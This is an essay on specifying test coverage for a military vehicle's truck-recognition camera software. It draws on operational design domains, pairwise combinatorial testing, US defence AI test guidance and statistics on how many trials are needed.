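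Radar researchers have applied this idea for decades to MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) describes two kinds of test. Under "standard operating conditions", the recogniser must distinguish up to ten types of vehicle in images much like those it trained on. Under "extended operating conditions", the radar may view the vehicle from a much steeper angle, or the vehicle may have a turned turret or different equipment on its hull. Scoring the two separately keeps a good result under familiar conditions from hiding a bad one under unfamiliar conditions.

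However, the labels have not stayed fixed. According to the survey, researchers have invented so many versions of both tests that they can no longer compare their methods directly. The Army's climate categories have avoided this problem because each has a defining temperature that nobody can change without notice. A coverage specification needs equally firm definitions for fog, snow cover and other conditions.

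A later review, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), adds to the list forms of deliberate interference that weather categories would not cover, such as electronic jamming and small image changes designed to fool the model.

### The operational design domain

Developers of automated vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. *ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (2023) quotes the usual definition, which comes from the engineering standard SAE J3016 and includes limits on environment, geography and time of day. A shuttle bus's domain might be dry daytime driving on one campus.

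The international standard ISO 34503 provides a common list for writing these limits. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives its three main headings as scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, such as traffic. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) reproduces part of the list, with entries for wind, fog, airborne particles, road surface and rain. Rain is measured in millimetres an hour, which is much more useful to a tester than "bad weather".

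ISO 34503 also distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, which describes where the vehicle will actually operate. An army could do the same, with the places and seasons in which it expects to fight as the target domain and the conditions in which tests have shown the recogniser to work as the design domain. The buyer should know about any condition in the target domain that the design domain does not cover.

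*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) criticises the standard for calling its list a taxonomy of design domains. The list names attributes that any road environment might have, whereas a design domain is a choice of limits on those attributes. A supplier could therefore adopt the entire list without saying whether its system works in fog.

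A specification also has to state whether it covers conditions that it doesn't mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two conventions in OpenODD, an industry format for writing design domains. A restrictive definition excludes anything unmentioned from the domain, while a permissive one includes it. If a recogniser's specification omits dust by mistake, a permissive definition means the supplier has promised that the recogniser works in dust, although nobody has tested it. The restrictive convention is safer for a recogniser because the same omission narrows the promise, leaving the buyer with no assurance about dust.

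Papers that adapt these lists differ on whether to include air temperature. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) simplifies ISO 34503 by keeping weather that affects sight or grip, such as fog, snow and ice, and dropping wind and temperature. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) lists air temperature beside brightness, contrast and blur. Both choices are reasonable. The aeronautical list is for a whole product, including hardware that can overheat, while the driving taxonomy is for comparing what different vehicles can do. A specification for the recogniser alone can leave air temperature out of its required combinations, as long as testers still record it.

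The published example closest to a military camera is in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), which describes a drone detection system. One of its scenarios takes place at 2 p.m. on a clear winter day in Europe, with buildings up to 15 metres high in the background and the sun in view on the left. A drone 50 cm wide approaches from 450 metres away at 1 metre per second. The description includes almost everything needed to restage the scene, but it does not give the air temperature.

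### Coverage of combinations

A design domain can set limits without specifying which combinations of conditions inside them must be tested. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, addresses this with a basic measure: the share of all possible combinations of a given size that appear in a test set. Full coverage of pairs requires each value of each factor to appear at least once with each value of every other factor. For example, rain must appear at night, at dusk and in daylight, but not necessarily at night in front of every kind of background.

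Erin Lanus, Laura Freeman, Richard Kuhn and Raghu Kacker adapted the method to machine-learning data in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021). Lanus and colleagues also developed a measure of the difference between two sets of data, which *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains:

difference = combinations in set A but not in set B ÷ combinations in set A

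Suppose a recogniser will operate in places that contain 200 pairs of conditions, and its training images contain 150 of them. The difference is the share of pairs missing from the images, 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. The tester can also list the 50 missing pairs, which is more useful than the number because it shows what to film next.

The evidence that this coverage improves recognition is encouraging but limited. Lanus and colleagues found that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used coverage to choose test sets that were hard for a model and training sets that made it more robust. The images in that study were handwritten digits, which do not vary in weather, distance or camouflage. At the Danish harbour, however, detectors trained on images from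 all of February did no better than detectors trained on the same number of images from one day. Variety probably helps only when it includes the differences that the recogniser will later have to handle.

Cody and colleagues also point out that the method describes only the data, so a tester can use it without access to the model. This suits a military buyer whose supplier keeps the model secret.

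### What US defence guidance asks for

Three recent US Department of Defense documents on testing AI-enabled systems address operating conditions. All three call for coverage, but none includes a standard list of conditions or uses the climatic categories.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which tries a system in realistic use. Testers must define criteria for an adequate test, such as whether a dataset contains the same interactions between features as the operational environment. That example is very close to combinatorial coverage. Test plans must also describe how the data cover the expected operating conditions. The manual calls for an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data, stays hidden from the developers, and contains some unfamiliar conditions. It does not mention any climatic standard in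 its text or references.

Developmental testing takes place earlier, while engineers can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists questions for this stage, beginning with "Do the data cover the system's operational domain?" Testers should also check whether categories and situations occur in the data with the same frequency and in the same combinations as in the mission. The guidebook's references include the 2021 paper by Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker and a military standard on system safety, but not MIL-STD-810.

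The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closest to a list. Its weather factors include temperature, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, sun angle and visibility. It lists vegetation, structures, colours, and snow and ice under terrain, and other vehicles, pedestrians and wildlife under background. It offers these as examples and sets no levels or limits. The department estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily number in the "billions to trillions of combinations", so it recommends designed experiments and simulation to choose among them. This guidebook cites no climatic standard either.

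Newer guidance does not seem to have changed this. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), from the Department of War, as the department now calls itself, is about cyber security. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries from 2026 on acquisition and requirements procedures, but it is incomplete because it omits the autonomous systems guidebook. According to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office that issues the department's AI testing methods became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, so future guidance may appear under that name.

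A programme manager therefore has climate requirements for the vehicle in one set of documents and a general requirement for test coverage in another, and someone has to write the list that connects them.

### A worked example for a vehicle's recogniser

Suppose an agency is buying a vehicle with a daylight camera and software that recognises trucks. The test planner chooses six factors:

| Factor | Levels |
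|---|---|
| Climate category | Hot, basic, cold, severe cold |
| Light | Direct sun, overcast, twilight, night |
| Ground cover | Bare soil, grass, patchy snow, full snow |
| Precipitation | None, light rain, heavy rain, falling snow |
| Background | Open ground, rocks and scrub, trees, buildings |
| Visibility | Over 5 km, 1 to 5 km, under 1 km |

A test cell combines one choice from each row, such as basic, twilight, grass, light rain, trees, and 1 to 5 km. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 possible cells, far too many to film.

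Pairs of values are much more manageable. The five factors with four levels form 10 pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of values, for a total of 160. Visibility forms a pair with each of those five factors, and each has 12 pairs of values, which adds 60. That makes 220 pairs of values, and every cell contains 15 of them.

Covering every pair takes at least 16 cells, because climate and light alone have 16 pairs and each cell can contain only one of them. Sixteen cells are enough for the five four-level factors, but not for every pair that involves visibility as well. To cover those too, the planner spreads two of the visibility levels across the first 16 cells, then adds four cells for the third level, for a total of 20. In the four added cells, every other factor takes each of its four values once.

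Climate alone needs only four cells, one for each category. Here is a set that a team might easily collect, because it needs only good weather:

| Climate | Light | Ground cover | Precipitation | Background | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Direct sun | Bare soil | None | Open ground | Over 5 km |
| Basic | Direct sun | Grass | None | Open ground | Over 5 km |
| Cold | Direct sun | Full snow | None | Open ground | Over 5 km |
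| Severe cold | Direct sun | Full snow | None | Open ground | Over 5 km |

These cells cover all the climate categories but only 38 of the 220 pairs, or 17 percent. Climate forms 20 of the 38 with the other factors, ground cover forms another 12, and the four factors that never change form 6 among themselves. The set has no night, rain, fog, trees or buildings. Four cells can contain at most 60 pairs, or 27 percent, however much the team varies the factors.

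A much larger test can have the same fault. If the team filmed every combination of climate, light, ground cover and background, but only in dry weather with good visibility, it would fill 256 cells but cover only 129 of the 220 pairs. The set of 20 cells covers all 220.

The planner needs to remove some combinations. Snow is so rare in the hot deserts that the plan could exclude patchy snow, full snow and falling snow there. Heavy rain does not occur with visibility over 5 km, because rain at the Department of Defense's design rate cuts the visual range to about 1.1 km. These four exclusions leave 216 pairs and 2,368 cells.

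The planner has to make the exclusions before choosing the cells. A cell with full snow in a hot desert also contains 14 other pairs, and some of them may appear nowhere else in the set. If the team skips the cell when it finds no snow at Yuma, it loses those pairs too.

### How many encounters are enough

A single image is enough to count a cell as covered, but it is almost no evidence of reliability. If a recogniser finds the truck in all of n independent trials, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of p that satisfies:

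(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 300 trials, p is 0.00994, or about 1 percent. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by n.

This limit applies to the whole mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose the agency collects 15 encounters in each of the 20 cells and the recogniser never fails:

| Part of the test | Encounters without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 300 | 1.0% |
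| One climate category (5 cells) | 75 | 3.9% |
| One cell | 15 | 18% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise the 1 percent failure rate even if the recogniser missed nearly a fifth of trucks in one cell. That figure also weights every cell equally. To predict the failure rate in service, the tester would have to weight the cells by how often their conditions occur.

To set a 1 percent limit for each of the 20 cells, the agency would need 300 encounters per cell, or 6,000 in all. At 50 encounters a day, that would take a team 120 days. All 3,072 cells would require 921,600 encounters, or about 50 years of daily work.

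Most recognisers fail far more than 1 percent of the time, so testers will usually estimate a failure rate instead of hoping to see no failures. If the true miss rate is 30 percent, 300 independent encounters give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and 15 encounters give about 23. With 15, testers might detect a complete breakdown in one cell, but they could not tell whether trees were slightly harder than buildings.

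Successive video frames are not independent trials. At 30 frames a second, 300 frames show one truck for ten seconds, usually against almost the same background. If the recogniser finds the truck in the first frame, it will probably find it in the next. In the extreme case, every frame gives the same result, so the clip amounts to one trial, and one success leaves any failure rate up to 95 percent plausible.

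Testers can estimate how much a set of clips is worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) r)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames in each clip, and r is the correlation between results in the same clip. With 30 clips of 10 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 55 independent trials. If the recogniser makes no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 5 percent instead of 1 percent. The tester can't measure r from a test without failures, so they have to take it from earlier trials or, more cautiously, count each clip as one trial.

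Separate clips can also be too alike, for example if they show thirty passes by the same truck along the same track in the same afternoon's sunlight. A good specification would define an encounter as a new approach with a different position or route, and require several vehicles, sites and days in every cell.

### What the climate category is for

In this plan, the climatic design category still sets the temperatures for chamber tests of the camera and computer, and those tests need no change. It also helps the planner choose sites and seasons. A Cold requirement, for example, means visiting somewhere like Fort Greely in winter for full snow, in spring for patchy snow and in summer for grass. The category also helps rule out combinations that hardly ever occur, such as snow in a hot desert.

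The planner has to be careful with exclusions because a category describes the worst month. Rain and green grass occur in Siberia in summer, so the planner cannot exclude them from the severe cold cells unless the specification limits those cells to winter. If a vehicle is not required to operate in severe cold, the planner can drop that whole level.

The team could also drop climate from the table of factors, since light, ground cover and visibility describe the image more directly. That would leave 768 possible cells, 16 of which could cover all 144 pairs. Keeping climate requires about four more cells, but this seems worthwhile because the team then has to film each kind of light, background and weather in several parts of the world, with different soils, plants and buildings that the other factors don't describe.

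The planner could replace the row's four temperature categories with the four large environments in the 2008 draft revision of AR 70-38. This would put Panama and Maryland in separate categories without changing the number of cells before exclusions. The chamber tests would keep the temperature categories.

### What to record with each image

Measurements are more useful than labels because testers can regroup them later. If testers log only "visibility under 1 km", nobody can tell whether the recogniser began to fail at 800 metres or at 300.

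| Subject | What to record |
|---|---|
| Target | Model, paint, load, dirt or snow on it, and how long the engine has been running or off |
| View | Distance, direction, height of the camera, size of the target in pixels, and how much of it is hidden |
| Sensor | Camera and lens model, settings, time since the last calibration, and any dirt, water or ice on the window |
| Light | Date, time and position, from which software can calculate the height of the sun, with cloud and artificial light |
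| Air | Visual range at the site, type and rate of precipitation, dust, temperature, humidity and wind |
| Ground and background | Plants, snow depth, wetness, type of background, and nearby objects that resemble the target |
| Thermal cameras only | Surface temperatures of the target and of the ground behind it |
| Test | Site, climate category in the 1979 edition of AR 70-38, clip number, and versions of the model and software |

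Software can fill in some of this. *VLC Fusion* (2025) describes automatically answering yes-or-no questions about images in a military target-recognition dataset, such as whether the terrain is mostly flat, the sky is overcast, or dust or haze is present. These labels are quick to produce, but they aren't measurements. Several of the questions also overlap, since an image that looks "arid" will often look "barren" and have only sparse vegetation. Treating these as separate factors would create many pairs that describe the same desert conditions.

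The Department of Defense recommends that every dataset have a data card recording where the data came from, how the developers processed them and their known limits. A card describes the dataset as a whole, so it can't replace a log for each image. If a recogniser fails in 12 encounters, the tester needs those logs to find out what the 12 had in common.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The example is clearly incomplete because all six factors describe the environment and none describes the target or the sensor. If the planner adds vehicle type, distance and viewing angle, with four levels each, the number of possible cells rises from 3,072 to 196,608, but fewer than 30 cells can still cover every pair. An extra factor therefore adds few cells to a pairwise test, so a planner who is unsure about one should usually include it.

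Some difficult conditions depend on how two things relate, so no single factor captures them. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* gives the example of an object with the same colour as something in its surroundings. If the specification listed both a white truck and full snow, pairwise coverage would require testing them together. But if "paint" had only the levels "light" and "dark", a team could film a cream truck on snow and count the pair as covered. The paper also notes that random sampling is very unlikely to produce such cases, so the specification should name and require them.

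Even a long list will omit some conditions, and a coverage figure can't reveal which ones. Testers can deliberately vary unlisted conditions by changing the trucks, routes and days, which gives them some chance of seeing the effect of an unknown factor. The log then helps them identify it. If most failures happened on wet roads, they can add wetness to the next version of the list.

### Three or more conditions together

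Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as haze, wet soil and dusk. In the example, a set of 20 cells can cover at most 20 of the 48 combinations of light, ground cover and visibility. Across all six factors, it can cover at most 400 of the 1,120 three-value combinations, or 36 percent.

Covering them all would take at least 64 cells. At 300 encounters per cell, that is 19,200 encounters, or more than a year at 50 a day. A planner could reduce the work by testing every combination of only the few factors most likely to act together. Light, ground cover and visibility all affect contrast, so the planner could film all 48 of their combinations and vary the other factors across the same cells.

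Higher coverage may still not be enough. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense warns that designed experiments, including test sets built to cover combinations, may miss some of a learned model's behaviour because the model's results can change abruptly between tested points.

The department recommends adding tests that search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. This search can be done within a cell as well as between cells, since a recogniser might pass at the visual range the team happened to film and fail at another within the same level. Most of the search has to be done in simulation, so the team should try to reproduce the worst failures outdoors before relying on those findings.

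### Cells with too little in them

A coverage score can also be high when the data are thin, because a cell with one image counts the same as a cell with a thousand. In the road images that Herd and colleagues tested, fog at dawn or dusk would count as covered, although only 22 people appeared in those conditions. A coverage report should therefore give the number of independent encounters in every cell and mark any cell below an agreed minimum as untested.

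A cell with many encounters can still lack variety. For example, the cell for trees in the Basic category could contain 300 encounters, all from one wood in Maryland in June. The specification could require at least three sites for each cell, and one of the sites for this cell could be in Panama. The agency could also reserve one site for the final test, keeping the developers away from it until then and its images out of the training data. If the recogniser does much worse there than at the other sites, the cells are too broad or the list lacks a factor that matters.
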